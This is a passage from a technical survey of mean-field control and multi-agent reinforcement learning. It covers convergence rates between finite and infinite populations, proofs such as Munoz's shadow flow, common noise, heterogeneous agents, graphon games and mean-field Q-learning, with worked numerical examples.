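Gu and colleagues also assume that policies are Lipschitz in the distribution. The epidemic planner's rule violates this assumption because it switches from everybody socialising to nobody socialising at a threshold. The easy inequality still holds, because a decentralised policy can reach W from a known start, and such a policy has ρ = 0. For the hard inequality, the theorem bounds the reward of N agents only if they react smoothly to the crowd and choose their actions independently given the crowd. It leaves open whether abrupt reactions or correlated actions could achieve much more.

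### Finite states and kinks

*Finite State N-Agent and Mean Field Control Problems* (Cecchin, 2021) closed this gap for continuous time, a finite horizon and finitely many states. The controller sees every agent and may give each one a different instruction. The theorem requires transition rates and costs to be Lipschitz in the distribution, but it does not require convexity, smoothness of the policy or a discount condition. Under these assumptions, W_N and W differ by at most C/√N, and every optimal policy for the limit is within C/√N of the best that N agents can do.

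Cecchin's proof treats the N-agent problem as a numerical approximation of the limit. In continuous time agents move one at a time, and a move from state i to state j shifts the distribution by 1/N. The equation for W_N therefore contains difference quotients such as

N × [W_N(μ + (e_j − e_i)/N) − W_N(μ)],

where e_i is the distribution with everybody in state i. The equation for W has derivatives in their place. So W_N is what a computer would produce by solving the limit's equation on a grid with spacing 1/N. For equations of this type, the error is of order √(spacing) when the solution may have kinks, which gives 1/√N.

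The value function can have kinks even when rewards and transitions are smooth, because two plans may be equally good. In the epidemic with two steps left, socialising and keeping away are equally good at 25% infected, and the slope of the value jumps from −2.75 to −2 at that point. Suppose each of 100 agents starts infected with probability 0.25. A controller who sees the actual share infected can pick the better action on either side of the threshold, and earns about 0.014 more than the limit value of −0.25. This advantage shrinks like 1/√N, to about 0.0013 with 10,000 agents.

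When the limit's value function has no kinks, the error is of order 1/N. *An Algebraic Convergence Rate for the Optimal Control of McKean-Vlasov Dynamics* (Cardaliaguet, Daudin and colleagues, 2023) gives the short argument for agents in continuous space. The limit's value function solves the equation for N agents except for a leftover sum of N terms, each of order 1/N² if the second derivatives are bounded. This sum is therefore of order 1/N, and a standard comparison of the two equations gives the same order for the difference between the values.

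The value function is smooth if costs are smooth and convex in the distribution. Convexity here means that a mixture of two crowds never costs more than the average of their costs. Under his version of the convexity assumption, Cecchin also proved that the optimal path is unique and that the empirical distribution of optimally controlled agents converges to it. This is stronger than convergence of values, because values can converge even if the real group follows a different plan of nearly equal value.

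Error bounds for smooth problems without convexity lie in between. *Sharp Convergence Rates for Mean Field Control* (Cardaliaguet, Jackson and colleagues, 2023) showed that the error is of order 1/N around starting points from which the best plan is unique and stable. These points form an open and dense set, so there is one arbitrarily close to any starting point. However, the constant depends on the region and is not guaranteed to stay bounded as the region approaches a kink. For sufficiently smooth periodic problems, Daudin, Delarue and Jackson proved a rate of 1/√N that holds uniformly over all starting points, and gave an example in which it cannot be improved.

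In their example, costs depend only on the average position of the crowd, so the limit problem reduces to steering a single point. With N agents, the average position also fluctuates randomly, with variance proportional to 1/N, which adds a small diffusion term of that size to the equation for the value function. This term smooths the kinks in the value function and has its greatest effect there.

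### Agents in continuous space

In the previous section's last example, with 1,000 people on 10,000 grid cells, the mean field gives almost no information about who is in which cell. The problem is worse in continuous space, where N points and a smooth density are always at distance 2, the maximum under the measure used so far. Theorems for continuous states instead use the transport distance, which is the average distance one must move the mass of one distribution to turn it into the other.

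In the standard model, each agent moves in d dimensions with a velocity that the controller chooses, plus independent random motion. The objective adds up two penalties over time, one convex in the agents' speed and the other Lipschitz in their distribution with respect to the transport distance. The distribution does not appear in the equations of motion.

A natural guess for the error is the transport distance between a distribution and N independent samples from it. In the worst case this is of order

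- N^(−1/2) for d = 1,
- N^(−1/2) √(log N) for d = 2,
- N^(−1/d) for d ≥ 3.

The last rate arises because a fixed number of points lie farther apart in higher dimensions. A million points in a unit cube are about 0.01 apart in three dimensions and 0.25 apart in ten.

The easy inequality holds at this rate because N agents can each follow an independent copy of the limit's optimal plan. The hard inequality took several years to prove. Cardaliaguet, Daudin and colleagues gave the first general proof with an error that shrinks like a power of N. They divided the agents into subgroups with similar velocities and showed that each subgroup behaves almost like independent agents. They did not compute the exponent, which they described as clearly not optimal. They noted that the corresponding question for competing agents remained open, because N players produce N coupled equations instead of one.

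Daudin, Delarue and Jackson then obtained an explicit exponent and conjectured that the true rate is the sampling rate. Alekos Cecchin, Daudin, Jackson and Mattia Martini improved the exponent for seven or more dimensions. In July 2026, Munoz proved the conjecture in *The Optimal Rate of Convergence in Mean Field Control*. The theorem holds for agents on a torus (a box whose opposite sides are joined) from every starting configuration, without the extra condition on the curvature of the costs that the earlier explicit bounds needed. No better rate is possible under these assumptions in two or more dimensions.

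The table compares the bounds on how much N agents can outperform the mean-field limit. The last two columns set all constants to 1 and N to one million.

| Bound | Exponent of 1/N | d = 3 | d = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daudin, Delarue and Jackson | just below 2/(3d + 6) | 0.16 | 0.46 |
| Cecchin, Daudin, Jackson and Martini | 1/(d + 7) for even d, 1/(d + 6) for odd d | 0.22 | 0.44 |
| Munoz | 1/d | 0.01 | 0.25 |

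In three dimensions, the new theorem improves a weak guarantee to a useful one. In ten dimensions, the best possible guarantee is still weak, and halving the error takes 1,024 times as many agents. The worst case requires costs that depend on the fine detail of agents' positions. For the smooth periodic problems with a 1/√N rate, the corresponding figure at one million agents is 0.001 in any dimension, although the theorem requires more smoothness as the dimension rises. An engineer with a high-dimensional problem therefore needs to know whether the reward depends on a few broad features of the agents' distribution or on their exact arrangement.

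### The shadow flow

A law of large numbers does not directly prove the hard inequality, because it requires independence and a controller can correlate the agents arbitrarily. Their empirical distribution may follow a different path on each run, whereas the limit problem allows only deterministic paths.

If the agents had no random motion of their own, this would not matter. N moving points, each with mass 1/N, would form a distribution that moves according to the limit's rules. Every plan for N agents would then also be a plan for the infinite population, so W_N could not exceed W. With random motion this fails, because the limit's distribution must spread out smoothly, while N agents moving randomly are still N points.

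Munoz restores the correspondence by constructing a "shadow flow" for one fixed realisation of all the randomness, which also fixes the velocities the agents used. The shadow flow starts from the agents' empirical distribution and consists of N pieces of mass 1/N, one for each agent. Over a short interval, each piece moves with its agent's velocity. If the agent receives random kicks, the piece also spreads out as heat does. At the end of the interval, Munoz divides the total mass into N new pieces and matches them to the agents so that the average distance is as small as possible. This step moves no mass, so the distribution stays the same. These steps repeat, and the interval length goes to zero at the end of the proof.

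Rematching keeps the shadow flow close to the agents on average, with an error at the sampling rate. Without it, an agent and its piece would drift apart, and velocities meant for one location would move mass at another. The proof needs independence only for the random kicks.

The exponent comes from a trade-off. Blurring a distribution over a length ℓ changes it by about ℓ in transport distance, and for d ≥ 3 the random fluctuations that remain have size about N^(−1/2) ℓ^(1 − d/2). The two are equal when ℓ = N^(−1/d).

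For each realisation, the shadow flow is a path that the infinite population could follow. Its velocity at any point is a weighted average of the agents' velocities. Since the cost of speed is convex, averaging raises it by at most a small matching error. The crowd costs differ little because the two distributions are close. W is at least the reward of the shadow flow for every realisation, so averaging over realisations gives W ≥ W_N − error.

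### One dimension

In one dimension, cooperating agents achieve a smaller error than the rate for independent sampling. N independent samples on a circle are about N^(−1/2) away from the distribution they come from, while N evenly spaced points are only about 1/N away from the uniform distribution. A controller can therefore reduce the error by keeping the agents evenly spaced, but their random motion keeps disturbing the spacing, and correcting it takes energy.

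Munoz proved that the best exponent is 4/7. For the harder direction, the proof adds a correction to the shadow flow that cancels the K broadest waves in the random fluctuations. The correction uses energy of order K³/N and leaves fluctuations of order 1/√(NK). Both are of order N^(−4/7) when K = N^(1/7). With a million agents, K is about 7 and the error is about 0.0004, compared with 0.001 for independent samples.

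The easy inequality now also needs a new proof, because independent copies of the limit's plan only achieve an error of order N^(−1/2). Munoz has the agents start from a random arrangement that favours even spacing and then keep their relative positions as the crowd moves. The resulting bound has an extra factor of (log N)^(1/7), which Munoz conjectures is unnecessary.

No comparable improvement is possible in higher dimensions. For d ≥ 3, random samples are as good as the best placement, up to a constant factor. For d = 2, careful placement would remove the factor √(log N) from the error, but the random motion recreates irregularities faster than it is worthwhile for agents to correct them.

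The theorem assumes that random motion acts on every agent in every direction. A vehicle whose engine is noisy but whose position changes only through its speed does not satisfy this assumption. Munoz leaves such problems open, though they matter for many applications, and expects them to require substantially new ideas.

### Shocks that hit everyone

Suppose each agent's position receives an independent shock with standard deviation 1 and a common shock with standard deviation 0.5. The average position of N agents then has variance 1/N + 0.25. With 10,000 agents its standard deviation is 0.5001, and with infinitely many it is 0.5. Carmona and Laurière stress that common sources of randomness can keep the population correlated even in the infinite limit. The mean field is then the distribution of the population given the common shocks so far, and the lifted equation gains an expectation over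 the next one:

Q(μ, h) = r(μ, h) + γ E[max over h′ of Q(μ′, h′)],

where μ′ is the random next distribution.

With common noise, decentralised policies may be inadequate at every N, even where they sufficed without it. Suppose a shock leaves either 20% or 80% of the population on the left, with equal probability. Moving costs 0.2 per agent, and any remaining imbalance costs |x − 1/2|, where x is the share on the left after the moves. A planner who sees the distribution moves 30% of the population to the other side, at a cost of 0.06. If agents know only their own side, the best they can do is move with probability 1/2, which also restores the balance but costs 0.1. The difference of 0.04 persists in the limit, so the agents need to observe the distribution or the shock to match the planner.

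Common randomness can arise within the system. Cui and colleagues study a scheduling problem in which many schedulers send jobs to a few queues. The schedulers' choices average out, but the queue lengths stay random and affect every scheduler. Cui and colleagues proved that, if rewards and transitions are continuous, the limit's optimal policy, which responds to the queue lengths, is approximately optimal for sufficiently many schedulers. The result gives no convergence rate, and it assumes that each scheduler's own state (the set of queues within its reach) is drawn afresh at every step.

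Many of the convergence rates still hold with common noise. Cardaliaguet, Daudin and colleagues include it in their theorem, as do Motte and Pham. Munoz's sampling rate holds for additive common noise, which pushes all agents in the same direction by the same amount. The rate remains optimal for d ≥ 2, and its constant doesn't depend on the strength of the common noise. This is because, when positions are measured relative to the accumulated common push, the agents behave as if there were no common noise, and the shadow flow tracks them as before. For d = 1, the common-noise theorem gives N^(−1/2), without the improvement of the exponent to 4/7. The change of coordinates doesn't remove noise whose effect varies from place to place, such as a storm that hits one district, and the theorem doesn't cover such noise. Cecchin's result for finite states excludes common noise.

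### Learning from a sample of agents

The results above replace N agents with infinitely many, but one can also replace them with fewer. *Mean-Field Sampling for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Anand, Karmarkar and Qu, 2024) studies one global agent, such as a dispatcher, and N identical local agents. The learner solves the problem for k local agents as if they were the whole population. When the full group acts, the global agent draws a new random sample of k local agents at each step and chooses its action using the policy learned for the smaller problem. Each local agent does the same with a sample of k − 1 others.

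The reward falls short of the optimum by at most order 1/√k, up to logarithmic factors, regardless of N. Similarly, the accuracy of an opinion poll depends mainly on how many people answer and hardly at all on the size of the country. The learner saves memory. The following figures show the number of distributions to store and the sampling error for a true share of 20%, when local agents have 5 states.

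| Agents counted | Possible distributions | Standard deviation of the share |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,001 | 0.13 |
| 25 | 23,751 | 0.08 |
| 100 | 4,598,126 | 0.04 |
| 1,000 | about 42 billion | 0.013 |

The 2024 algorithm counts agents by state and action together, which makes its table much larger. With 2 actions there are ten combinations, and 25 agents can be distributed over them in about 52 million ways. Anand and Karmarkar (2026), in *Learning Approximate Nash Equilibria in Cooperative Multi-Agent RL via Mean-Field Subsampling*, avoid this by alternating between training the global agent and training the local agents. The global agent learns a best response to a fixed local policy, using a table over the states of k sampled agents. The local agents, which see only their own state and the global agent's, then learn a shared best response to the global policy. The algorithm accepts a new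 policy only if it raises the estimated reward by more than a set tolerance.

This procedure ends at an approximate Nash equilibrium, where neither side can gain more than order 1/√k by changing its policy alone. Such an equilibrium can be far from the best joint plan. Suppose a coordinator and its robots each choose a site for the next day. A day's work is worth 1 if both are at site A, 10 if both are at site B, and nothing if they are at different sites. If both always choose A, neither side can improve by changing its policy alone, but they earn a tenth of what is possible. The 2024 guarantee is stronger because it bounds the gap from the true optimum, but it requires local agents to observe one another.

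The constants are also large. The 2026 bound on the global agent's loss, as a fraction of the highest possible discounted reward, is

(2 / (1 − γ)) × [√(ln(2k |S| |A_g|) / (2k)) + 1/√k],

where A_g is the set of the global agent's actions, and errors from limited training data come on top. With γ = 0.9, 5 local states and 2 global actions, this is 5.9 for k = 100, which is no guarantee at all. It falls below 1 at about k = 4,600 and reaches 0.1 at about 600,000. The bound on the number of training samples for the whole procedure grows like k^(2|S| + 4.5), so with 5 states, quadrupling k to halve the error multiplies it by about 540 million.

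Anand and Karmarkar highlight the choice of k proportional to log N, for which the number of samples grows only as a power of log N. The error then shrinks like 1/√(log N), so increasing the number of agents from a million to a trillion reduces it by less than a third.

Both papers assume that local agents affect one another only through the global agent. A local agent's transitions depend on its own state and action and on the global agent's state, so the population update map cannot amplify errors through crowding or contagion. Neither paper covers the epidemic model, in which agents infect each other directly.

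## Agents that are only roughly alike

The bounds so far assume that all agents have the same rewards and transition probabilities. Real drivers, traders and patients differ, so a model that treats them as identical has an extra error that may not shrink as the group grows.

Suppose two roads never get congested. Half of the drivers earn 0.45 per trip on road 0 and 0.55 on road 1, and the other half earn the reverse. The average driver earns 0.5 on either road, so everyone taking road 0 is an equilibrium in a mean-field game built from averages. In the real game, half of the drivers would each gain 0.1 per trip by switching to road 1, however many drivers there are.

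### Measuring the asymmetry

Yardim and He (2024), in *Exploiting Approximate Symmetry for Efficient Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, measure how far a finite-horizon game is from exact symmetry. Each player i has its own transition probabilities P^i and reward R^i, which may depend on the full list of the other players' states and actions. The same population can therefore affect two players differently, and its effect can depend on which players are in each state and take each action, not only on how many.

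From any such game, they construct a mean-field game in three steps.

1. For each player, average P^i and R^i over all orderings of the other players. The results depend only on how many others are in each state and take each action.
2. Average over the N players, which gives one transition rule P and one reward R.
3. Fill in the gaps. The N − 1 other players can only form distributions in steps of 1/(N − 1), so P and R need values for all the distributions in between. A 1934 theorem by Kirszbraun guarantees that one can add these values without increasing the Lipschitz constants.

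Two parameters then compare the real game with the constructed one:

α = max ‖P^i(· | s, a, others) − P(· | s, a, μ)‖₁,

β = max |R^i(s, a, others) − R(s, a, μ)|.

Each maximum is over all players, states and actions, and over all arrangements of the other players that have distribution μ. Yardim and He call the game α, β-symmetric. An exactly symmetric game has α = β = 0. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, α is at most 2 and β is at most 1, so every such game fits the definition for some α and β. In the two-road example, α is 0 and β is 0.05.

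A single influential player can make β large. Suppose 1,000 businesses each choose one of two districts, and every shop earns an extra 0.5 if a particular department store opens in district A. Averaging over orderings replaces the store with a randomly chosen business, so the constructed reward is 0.5 times the share of businesses in A. If the store is the only business in A, each shop earns an extra 0.0005 in the constructed game and 0.5 in the real one, so β is nearly 0.5.

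Yardim and He therefore look for games with "no dominant players", in which each player changes the others' rewards and transitions by at most order 1/N. This condition keeps the Lipschitz constants of the constructed game from growing with N, but it doesn't make α and β small. For example, if trucks cause congestion and bicycles don't, no single vehicle has much effect on the others, but a road with 500 trucks is much more congested than one with 500 bicycles.

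### The price of each parameter

If all players use an equilibrium policy of the constructed game, then no player can gain more than order

H² (1 − L^H) / ((1 − L) √N) + α H² (1 − L^H) / (1 − L) + β H.

The term with √N is the bound for identical players. The other two don't contain N.

The reward term is the easiest to derive. A reward mismatch of β can make following the policy look better than it is by up to β per step, and deviating look worse by the same amount, so the term is at most 2βH over H steps. The drivers in the opening example gain exactly 2β = 0.1 per trip, so this part of the bound can't be improved.

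A mismatch in the transitions moves the whole population off course. The recursion for the distance D_t between the real crowd and the mean field becomes

D_{t+1} ≤ L D_t + sampling noise + α.

The dynamics amplify the transition mismatch α just as they amplify sampling noise, and if L is above 1, its effect can grow exponentially with the horizon H. The deviating player's own transitions are also off by up to α per step. The mismatch adds at least 2αH² to the explicit bound. With 10 steps and rewards between 0 and 1, the maximum total reward is 10. A reward mismatch of 0.01 then adds 0.2 to the bound, while a transition mismatch of the same size adds at least 2.

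Actual errors can be far smaller than the recursion's bound. For example, half of the agents in the epidemic model could be frail and half robust, with everybody socialising. The infection factor w is 0.9 for the frail and 0.7 for the robust, and the recovery probabilities are 0.1 and 0.3. The averages are the original 0.8 and 0.2, and α is 0.2. Starting from 1% infected, an infinite mixed population reaches 10.1% after five steps, while the model with identical agents predicts 9.7%. The distance between the two distributions is about 0.009. The recursion's bound is 3.2, which is above the largest possible distance of 2.

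The bound is so loose here because α measures the largest individual difference, while the differences between frail and robust agents mostly cancel in the total. But after five steps, 12.5% of the frail agents are infected, compared with 7.8% of the robust ones, so the two types have different incentives to avoid others. A model can therefore predict the total well and still produce the wrong policy for many agents.

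### Sorting players into groups

One remedy is to give each type of player its own policy. A multi-population mean-field game has K populations, each with its own rewards, transition probabilities and distribution. A representative agent from each population responds to all K distributions. With two populations, the drivers in the opening example each take the road they prefer, and the error disappears.

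Few real groups divide so neatly. Cont and Hu (2025), in *Homogenization and Mean-Field Approximation for Multi-Player Games*, allow any division of the players into K groups, including groups whose members differ. They replace the members of each group with identical players, then let the groups become infinitely large. If every player uses the equilibrium policy of its group in the limit, then

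average exploitability ≤ finite-population error + heterogeneity error.

Suppose the state and action sets are finite and players respond only to the overall distribution. The finite-population error is then at most of order √(K/N), because smaller groups have noisier distributions. The heterogeneity error is a constant times the sum, over all steps, of two differences between the real players and their group models: the root-mean-square difference in rewards over all players, and the largest difference in any player's transition probabilities.

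Cont and Hu bound the average gain partly because players in the same group may start from different, known states. In the earlier proofs, players draw their starting states independently from one distribution, so they all have the same expected reward before the game begins, and one comparison with the limit covers them all. When starting states are known and different, a firm with a full warehouse has a different best response from a firm with an empty one. Cont and Hu therefore compare each firm with a representative firm that starts from the same state, then average the gains over all starting states.

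The average also gives little weight to outliers. If one firm in 10,000 has a reward that differs from its group's by 1, the root-mean-square difference is only 0.01, although β would be close to 1. But the bound guarantees little to that firm. If average exploitability among 1,000 players is 0.01, one player could gain 10 and the rest nothing, though at most a tenth of the players can gain more than 0.1. Someone who needs every participant to accept a policy has to use a worst-player bound like Yardim and He's, or check the outliers separately.

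Using more groups reduces the heterogeneity error but increases the finite-population error. Cont and Hu illustrate this with firms that choose how much to produce and how much raw material to order, at a market price that depends on total output. A share q of the firms pays one price for raw material, and the rest pay another. A model with a single representative firm, a common device in economics, has a heterogeneity error proportional to

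√(q(1 − q)) × (difference in cost).

A model with two types has none, but its finite-population bound is larger by a factor of √q + √(1 − q), which is at most 1.41. The model with two types is certain to have the smaller total bound once N exceeds

constant / (q(1 − q) × (difference in cost)²).

Halving the cost difference quadruples this threshold. If only 1% of the firms are of one type, the threshold is about 25 times as high as for an even split. The threshold comes from comparing upper bounds, so the true errors may cross at a different point.

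If players differ in a measurable characteristic that affects their rewards, K-means clustering, which minimises squared distances to group averages, finds approximately the best way to divide a large population into K groups. If the characteristic is a single number spread evenly between 0 and 1, the heterogeneity error is proportional to 1/K. With finitely many states and actions, the finite-population error for N players scales like √(K/N). The two errors balance when K grows like N^(1/3), and both then shrink like N^(−1/3). With a million players and all constants set to 1, 100 groups give an error of 0.01 from each source, compared with a total of 0.001 for identical players. The average error from continuous differences can therefore vanish as the population grows, but only if the number of groups grows too.

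One can also restore exact symmetry by making each player's characteristics part of its state, but this enlarges the state space. Cont and Hu note that, for continuous states, this can slow the convergence rate from N^(−1/d) to N^(−1/(d + m)), where d is the dimension of states and actions and m is the number of characteristics.

### Classes of cooperating agents

*On the Approximation of Cooperative Heterogeneous Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Mondal, Agarwal and colleagues, 2022) considers agents who share one objective, and bounds the difference between a policy's average reward with N agents and its average reward in the limit of infinitely many agents. The agents are divided into K classes of sizes N_1, …, N_K. Members of a class are identical, so there is no heterogeneity error. The result depends on how agents perceive the other classes.

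Consider a ride-hailing fleet with many cars and a few vans. If a driver's reward and transitions depend on the vans in each district as a share of the whole fleet, the error is of order

(√N_1 + … + √N_K) / N.

If they depend on the vans in each district as a share of all vans, it is of order

1/√N_1 + … + 1/√N_K.

The following values leave out the constants.

| Cars | Vans | Vans as a share of the fleet | Vans as a share of all vans |
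|---|---|---|---|
| 9,900 | 100 | 0.011 | 0.110 |
| 999,900 | 100 | 0.0010 | 0.101 |
| 990,000 | 10,000 | 0.0011 | 0.011 |

With 100 vans, the share of them in a given district fluctuates by several percentage points. If drivers respond to the district's vans as a share of the whole fleet, these fluctuations hardly matter, because vans are only 1% of the vehicles. If drivers respond to them as a share of all vans, the fluctuations have their full effect, and adding cars doesn't reduce it. Rewriting this second rule in terms of the whole fleet doesn't reduce the error either, because one percentage point of the vans is only 0.01 points of the fleet, so the rewritten rule has to be 100 times as sensitive.

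Mondal and colleagues also treat the case where agents respond only to the total number of vehicles in each district. The error bound then combines the fleet-share term with a term of order 1/√N. With K equal classes, the fleet-share term is √(K/N), so the bound gives no guarantee if every agent is its own class.

All three bounds need a discount condition like the restrictive one for identical agents. The condition is even stricter when agents respond to each class separately. For policies that ignore the distribution, it becomes γ(2Kκ + 1) < 1, so κ can be only half as large with two classes as with one.

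Class size matters in the same way when groups cooperate internally and compete with each other. Shao, Shen and Laurière (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning for Finite Space Mean-Field Type Games*, study a few large coalitions, such as rival fleets, each with a central player who chooses one policy for all its members. An equilibrium of the limit is an ε-Nash equilibrium between the finite coalitions, where ε is a constant times the largest value of

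|S_i| √|A_i| / √N_i

over the coalitions i, again under a discount condition. With equal numbers of states and actions, the smallest coalition determines the guarantee. The deviations are different from those in a multi-population game, because a whole coalition changes its policy at once and thereby changes the mean field.

### Agents on a network

Agents can also differ in whom they interact with. A trader may watch only a few competitors, and a person catches a disease from contacts rather than from the average citizen. The usual limit object for large networks is a graphon, a symmetric function G(u, v) with values between 0 and 1. Each agent has a label between 0 and 1, and G(u, v) is the strength of the connection between agents labelled u and v. A graphon is like a grey-scale image of the network's table of connections, viewed from far enough away that the pixels blur.

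In a graphon mean-field game, an agent with label u responds to its own weighted average of the population,

Z(u) = ∫ G(u, v) × (average influence of agents with label v) dv.

Each label has its own policy and distribution. If G is constant, every agent sees the same average, and if the agents are also identical, this is an ordinary mean-field game. If G is constant on blocks, for example 0.8 within two communities and 0.2 between them, it is a multi-population game. *Learning Graphon Mean Field Games and Approximate Nash Equilibria* (2021) introduced a discrete-time version of graphon mean-field games with finite-population guarantees. The paper computes equilibria either by grouping labels into classes or by converting the problem to a classical mean-field game.

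*Extended Graphon Mean-Field Games in Discrete Time* (Amini, Cao and colleagues, 2026) proves that for any ε and p above 0, if N is large enough and everyone uses the policy for their label, at least (1 − p)N of the N players can gain at most ε by deviating. The theorem doesn't give a rate, and Amini and colleagues describe the earlier discrete-time results as asymptotic too.

The exception is natural because a network can be close to its graphon overall while a few agents have unusual neighbours. The standard distance between the two, the cut norm, compares the total strength of connections between large sets of agents. Suppose 100 out of 10,000 agents are connected only to each other, while everyone else follows the graphon. These 100 agents are involved in only 2% of all pairs, so the distance is at most 0.02. But their environment is very different from the one their policy was designed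 for.

Most results also require a dense network, in which the number of neighbours grows in proportion to N. With 10,000 agents and a connection probability of 0.1, each agent has about 1,000 neighbours. If half of the population is in some state, the share of an agent's neighbours in that state has a standard deviation of about 0.016. With four neighbours, the standard deviation is 0.25 however large the network is. Amini and colleagues cite an extension to sparser networks, but an average over four neighbours would still be random.

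The September 2026 paper by Amini and colleagues adds interaction through actions. The earlier discrete-time models had finitely many states and actions, and agents responded to their neighbours' states. In the new model, actions can be any number in an interval, and agents respond to the joint distribution of states and actions. This covers traders whose portfolio sales push down the price for connected traders. The price depends on how fast the others are selling (their action) as well as on how much they still hold (their state).

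When agents act simultaneously, each agent's best action depends on the average action, which depends on everyone's best action. The existence theorem therefore assumes that this feedback is weak. A change in the average must change the best actions, and through them the average, by less than the original change. The reward must also be strongly concave in the action, so that each agent has exactly one best action. The required concavity increases with the horizon and the number of states, so the theorem is easiest to apply to short problems with few states.

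### Errors that shrink and errors that stay

Whether an asymmetry disappears in a large group depends on whether the model includes it and whether the relevant averages cover more agents as the group grows.

| Departure from symmetry | Error as N grows |
|---|---|
| Different known starting states | Vanishes on average over players |
| Known types, each a fixed share of the population | Vanishes like 1/√N |
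| A type with a fixed number of members, whose internal distribution affects others | Stays |
| A continuous characteristic, with more groups as N grows | Vanishes on average over players, but more slowly |
| Reward differences that the model averages away | Stays, up to 2βH |
| Transition differences that the model averages away | Can stay, and can grow with the horizon |
| A dense network close to a known graphon | Vanishes for all but a small share of players, no rate |
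| A fixed number of neighbours per agent | Can stay |
| One dominant player treated as an ordinary one | Can stay |

A dominant player must be modeled separately, like the dispatcher in the previous section. For the other persistent errors, more detailed data about the agents can help more than a larger group. Differences of 0.05 in the reward term equal the sampling noise, 1/√N, in a group of 400 agents. If the model averages such differences away, increasing the group to 40,000 reduces the noise to 0.005 but leaves the differences at 0.05.

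## Replacing neighbours by their average action

The error bounds so far compare N agents with an infinite population. *Mean Field Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Yang, Luo and colleagues, 2018), which made the name "mean field reinforcement learning" widely known, keeps the group finite. In its method, each agent responds to the average of its neighbours' actions instead of to each action separately.

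The method builds on Q-learning, in which an agent estimates the value Q(s, a) of taking action a in state s and acting well afterwards. In a group, this value also depends on what the others do. Yang and colleagues give the example of a 3 × 3 grid whose edges wrap around, so that every agent has four neighbours, and each agent chooses "up" or "down". An agent and its neighbours have 2^5 = 32 joint actions, but if only the share of neighbours choosing "up" matters, a table with 2 × 5 = 10 entries is enough.

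Averaging compresses only the actions. The state s still describes the whole system, and agents have to observe it along with their neighbours' actions, so their policies are not decentralised.

### From pairs to an average

Consider an agent who takes action a while its n neighbours take actions a_1, …, a_n. The derivation has four steps.

1. Assume that the agent's value is an average of pairwise terms, one for each neighbour: Q = (1/n) Σ_k q(s, a, a_k).
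2. Write each neighbour's action as a vector with a 1 for the chosen action and 0 for the others. The average of these vectors is the mean action ā, which lists the share of neighbours taking each action. Neighbour k deviates from it by δ_k = a_k − ā.
3. Expand each pairwise term around the mean action: q(a_k) = q(ā) + ∇q(ā) · δ_k + R_k/2. The remainder R_k = δ_k · ∇²q · δ_k contains the second derivatives of q at some point between ā and a_k.
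4. Average over the neighbours. Deviations from an average sum to zero, so the first-order terms vanish.

The result is

Q = q(s, a, ā) + (1/2n) Σ_k R_k,

and the method drops the last term.

Let M be the Lipschitz constant of the gradient of q. Yang and colleagues show that each R_k lies between −2M and 2M, so the error is at most M. Averaging the squared deviations exactly gives a tighter bound:

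error ≤ (M/2) (1 − Σ_i ā_i²),

where ā_i is the share of neighbours taking action i. The term in brackets is the probability that two neighbours, drawn at random with replacement, take different actions. It is 0 if all neighbours act alike, 1/2 if they split evenly between two actions, and 0.9 if they split evenly among ten. The error therefore depends on the curvature of q and the variety of the neighbours' actions. The number of neighbours does not enter the bound.

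Suppose there are two actions, the neighbours split evenly between them, and q = a_1² + a_2², where (a_1, a_2) is a neighbour's action vector. This function equals 1 for either action, so the agent's true value is 1. At the mean action (1/2, 1/2), q equals 1/2. The error is therefore 1/2 for any even number of neighbours. Since M = 2 here, the error also equals the tighter bound, M/4.

Every remainder in this example is +1, so the remainders don't cancel in the way Yang and colleagues expect for similar neighbours. The overview *Game-Theoretic Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2020) suggests that a large group can reduce the error through the law of large numbers, but that law brings the mean action close to its expected value without bringing each neighbour's action close to the mean.

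### What the average leaves out

With a finite set of actions, the remainder is avoidable. The average of the pairwise terms is exactly

Σ_i ā_i q(s, a, i),

so the mean action determines it without any error. In the example above, one can replace a_1² + a_2² by the constant 1, which has the same value at both real actions and the right value in between. A neural network that takes ā as an input and fits observed rewards can learn such a function. The bound on the remainder therefore describes one way of filling in values between real actions, and a trained learner may do much better.

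A network that takes the mean action ā as input can also represent rewards that violate the pairwise assumption. An average of pairwise terms is linear in the shares of neighbours choosing each action, so it can't describe a road that jams when more than half of the drivers take it, but a general function of ā can. In a symmetric anonymous game where each agent's neighbours are all the other agents, the mean action contains everything an agent needs to know about their actions. The mean action loses information when agents outside the neighbourhood matter, or when some neighbours matter more than others.

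He, Doshi and Banerjee (2021), in *Many-Agent Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability*, measured how much reward is lost by ignoring agents outside the neighbourhood. In their model of a business, each employee chooses between self-interest, the group's interest and a balance of the two, and part of the reward depends on everybody's choices. With four employees connected in a ring, limiting this group reward to pairs of neighbours leads to a total reward of 12, out of a possible 13. They then trained larger groups on several networks. The table gives the mean-field result as a percentage of the optimum.

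| Network | 27 agents | 100 agents |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 100 | 100 |
| Lattice | 89 | 79 |
| Circle | 85 | 84 |
| Star | 55 | 51 |
| Tree | 51 | 50 |

Adding agents did not close the gap on any of the networks. A method that counts how many agents in the whole group take each action reached the optimum every time. With 3 actions and 100 agents there are only 5,151 possible counts, so exact counting is feasible here. The mean-field version needed 43% fewer training episodes on average. But the counting method received information about every agent, while the mean-field learners received only their neighbours' average action. The comparison therefore shows the effect of seeing only neighbours more than the effect of averaging, which is consistent with the mean-field version's perfect score on the fully connected network, where every agent is a neighbour.

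### The convergence theorem

During training, an agent looks at its neighbours' latest mean action and chooses action a with probability proportional to exp(Q(s, a, ā)/T). The temperature T controls how random the choice is. After receiving reward r and reaching state s′, the agent updates its estimate:

Q(s, a, ā) ← (1 − α) Q(s, a, ā) + α [r + γ v(s′)],

where α is the learning rate and v(s′) is the expected value of the next state under the current policies. In the 3 × 3 example, an agent receives −2, −1, 0, 1 or 2 if 0, 1, 2, 3 or 4 neighbours make the same choice. There is no next state. With α = 0.1, an estimate of 0.82 followed by a reward of 2 becomes 0.82 + 0.1 × 1.18, or about 0.94.

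For games with finitely many states, Yang and colleagues state that these estimates converge to the values of a Nash equilibrium of the N-agent game. Their theorem assumes that

- agents try every combination of state and actions infinitely often, and rewards are bounded;
- the learning rates sum to infinity but their squares have a finite sum;
- the temperature falls to zero, so that agents end up choosing the best action;
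- in every stage game during training, the Nash equilibrium is either a global optimum or a saddle point.

A stage game is the one-shot game whose payoffs are the agents' current Q-values in some state. At a global optimum, every player receives the highest payoff that any joint choice could give it. At a saddle point, no player gains by deviating alone, and no player loses if the others deviate.

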